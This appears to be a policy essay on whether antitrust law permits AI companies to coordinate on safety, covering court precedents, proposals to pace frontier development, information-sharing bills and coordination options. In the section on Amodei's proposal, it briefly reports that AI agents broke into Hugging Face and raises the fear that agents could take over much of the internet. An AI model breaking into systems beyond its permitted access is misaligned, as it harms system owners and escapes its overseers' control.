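There is good reason to suspect that safety agreements can benefit the providers that make them. Suppose two providers each plan to spend 10 on a better model to win customers from the other. If both go ahead, their market shares don't change, each is 10 poorer, and customers get better products. If they agree not to, each saves 10 and customers go without the better products. Both providers would want that agreement even if the new models were perfectly safe, and they would have a strong incentive to call it a safety measure.

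The Supreme Court considered a similar safety argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred engineers from discussing prices with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to do cheap, hasty work that endangered the public. This is the race-to-the-bottom argument applied to engineering. The Court refused to consider whether it was true. It held that the Sherman Act assumes competition is good, and that anyone who disagrees should ask Congress for an exception. It said that excusing agreements about dangerous goods and services would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute".

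In 1990 the Court applied a similarly strict rule to lawyers in Washington who defended poor clients and had jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The lawyers said that better pay would mean better defence, but the Court still treated the boycott as price-fixing.

Not every safety agreement rests on the engineers' argument that competition itself was the danger. Providers that agreed to test for a specific fault, and to hold back only models that failed, would be closer to an industry that sets a product standard, and courts generally judge such standards under the rule of reason. Holland & Knight contrasts a promise to "collectively slow capability development" with a promise to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. The second is much safer legally, but in Gan's model that kind of cooperation leaves labs free to race and to trade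 part of the safety gain for speed.

Congress has given joint research partial protection from antitrust law. Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts judge qualifying research ventures by the rule of reason. Firms that have notified the government of their venture and then lose a lawsuit pay actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. As Felstead (2026) points out in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, the act excludes agreements that restrict output. It therefore covers research that providers might do during a pause, but not an agreement to pause.

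Uncertainty about the law can discourage even cooperation that a court would allow. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models they had already released, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may be why. In December 2024, the government withdrew its guidelines on what competitors may do together. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, officials asked for public comment on new guidelines in February 2026, and had issued none after comments closed in May. One submission proposed protecting research among firms that together hold less than 25% of a market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together hold about 80%, so the proposal would not protect joint research by these three firms, whose cooperation matters most for safety.

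### Amodei's proposal to pace the frontier

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. AI had begun to speed up AI development itself, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He feared that a similar group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's.
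2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to how fast they advance.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

A company can take the first step alone, and Anthropic said it would. The second requires coordination between companies, which raises antitrust questions. Amodei wrote that some of this coordination is "legally challenging" and needs government support. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes him as asking for a waiver that would let competing labs discuss joint limits on their pace.

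On 30 November, Amodei (2026) outlined in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* a law that would include a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that the law would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to work on its successor. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait on its own and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Section 1 covers only agreements, so it does not apply to a company that waits alone. But Anthropic wants everyone to wait four to six times as long as it will wait alone, which is what one would expect from the racing models.

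Some critics accept the danger. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives are producing a race to the bottom, but he objects to letting the industry police itself and adds that Amodei's company is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Sacks, by contrast, saw a plain attempt at collusion and told the companies to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to cover a coordinated slowdown, the administration similarly called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

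Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a way to structure safety talks until Washington provides better leadership. If rivals can already hold honest safety talks under existing law, an exemption mostly helps firms that want to agree on something more. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) presents a similar view as one of two positions in a debate. On this view, existing principles are enough to distinguish genuine, narrow safety cooperation from cooperation that is not.

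This objection is strong for sharing test results but weak for slowing down. The engineers' case suggests that a court might never consider whether a joint slowdown was honest, so companies that sincerely wanted one would need the exemption as much as companies that didn't.

Whether a slowdown would favour the leaders is also less clear than the critics suggest. A speed limit on every provider would tend to preserve their order, and a climb like Google's in autumn 2026 would take longer. But if only the leaders halved their pace, open-weight developers four months behind them and still moving at full speed would catch up in eight months. The leading firms therefore have a commercial reason, as well as a safety reason, to want the limit to cover everyone, so the breadth of the rule they ask for is very weak evidence of their motives.

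### Sharing threats without slowing down

The U.S. Senate's bipartisan *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced on 23 July 2026, takes a much smaller step. Senator Schiff's office's *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026) says it would let AI companies and researchers share information about security threats and coordinate their responses. A main target is distillation, in which someone trains a cheap model on the answers of an expensive one. Senator Banks's office's *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (2026) presents the bill chiefly as a defence against Chinese espionage.

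The protection is limited. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a company sued under antitrust law would have to prove that it had acted in good faith and only for security. The attorney general could still ask a court to stop the conduct. Price-fixing, dividing up markets and similar violations would stay illegal. A joint slowdown would probably count as one of these, so the bill doesn't give Amodei what he asked for. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that senators had at one stage secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill.

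Even this information sharing could be misused. If providers tell each other which customers they suspect of distillation, a startup that one of them wrongly bans could be banned by all of them. The bill would also keep the information that companies give the Justice Department out of public records, which would make sharing easier but make it harder for outsiders to scrutinize.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI share safety information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. According to an article on Just Security, xAI isn't a member and neither are any startups. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details about how the sharing works. If members learn about a dangerous fault months before everyone else, they can make their models safer, but they also gain an advantage over companies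 that couldn't join.

### Four ways to coordinate

| Option | Who sets the pace | Antitrust risk for the firms | Binds firms that refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share safety findings | Each firm | Low | No |
| Standards under public supervision | Each firm, once it meets standards that a public body approves | Low if the supervision is real | Only if a law makes the standards compulsory |
| Narrow exemption for a joint pause | The firms that take part, within limits set by Congress | Low inside those limits | No |
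| Legal rule | The government | None for obeying it | Yes |

Sharing findings is the easiest to defend, and competing firms have little reason to do enough of it on their own, since each would be helping its rivals. Sharing does not directly address speed.

Industry standards need supervision because firms can use them against rivals. In 1980, US makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic pipes at its annual meeting. The proposal lost by four votes. In 1988, the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* that antitrust law applied to their conduct. *The "Safety" Cartel* describes the same danger in AI, because a company that helps set a safety threshold has some influence over when a competitor's model passes it.

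A body that sets rules can protect established firms even when it is a state agency. In 2015 the US Supreme Court ruled against North Carolina's dental board, a state agency made up mostly of practising dentists, which had driven cheaper non-dentists out of the teeth-whitening business. Nobody in the state government was actively supervising the board. For AI, effective supervision would need officials who can test models themselves and reject standards that mainly keep competitors out.

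An exemption for joint pauses could be fairly narrow. Felstead suggests amending the cooperative research act to allow limits on output that are demonstrably linked to reducing risk, with a transparent process, a time limit and a way to review the decision. Specific events, such as the discovery of a dangerous capability, would trigger the exemption. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) describes a possible scheme in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses and tells the others, who pause similar work. Alaga and Schuett consider four versions: pauses that depend only on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests several developers' models, and a legal duty. The agreement carries the greatest antitrust risk, and using a shared auditor doesn't necessarily remove that risk, because rivals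 can also conspire through a go-between.

Government encouragement wouldn't protect the firms from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that tacit approval gave them no immunity. If the companies that signed the White House Accord moved from discussing safety standards to discussing speed, the administration's presence would not be a defence.

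The Defense Production Act might cover a safety agreement among AI providers. It lets the government sponsor agreements among competitors for national defence, with officials at the meetings, and gives the participants a defence against antitrust suits. In 2020 it let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. The Act is meant to increase production, however, so using it to slow an industry down would be new, and someone would surely challenge it in court.

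A legal rule avoids the antitrust problem because firms that obey the same law haven't made an agreement with each other. It also applies to companies that would never join an agreement. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, Amodei wrote that the most effective way to pace development is regulation covering all US frontier companies. He wants companies to work on voluntary standards at the same time because laws are slow, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

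New safety rules are also uncertain. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) described Senate talks about letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable care and send government auditors to test their products. Trump suggested that he wouldn't sign new rules. The FRONTIER Act would go further and let the secretary suspend a company's development if there is an "imminent catastrophic risk".

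Leading firms can still influence a safety rule when it is written into law. Since 1961 the Supreme Court has held that competitors may lobby the government together, even for a law that would hurt their rivals. Companies that can't legally agree among themselves to a 90-day wait may therefore jointly ask Congress to impose one on everybody, and may suggest who should be exempt.
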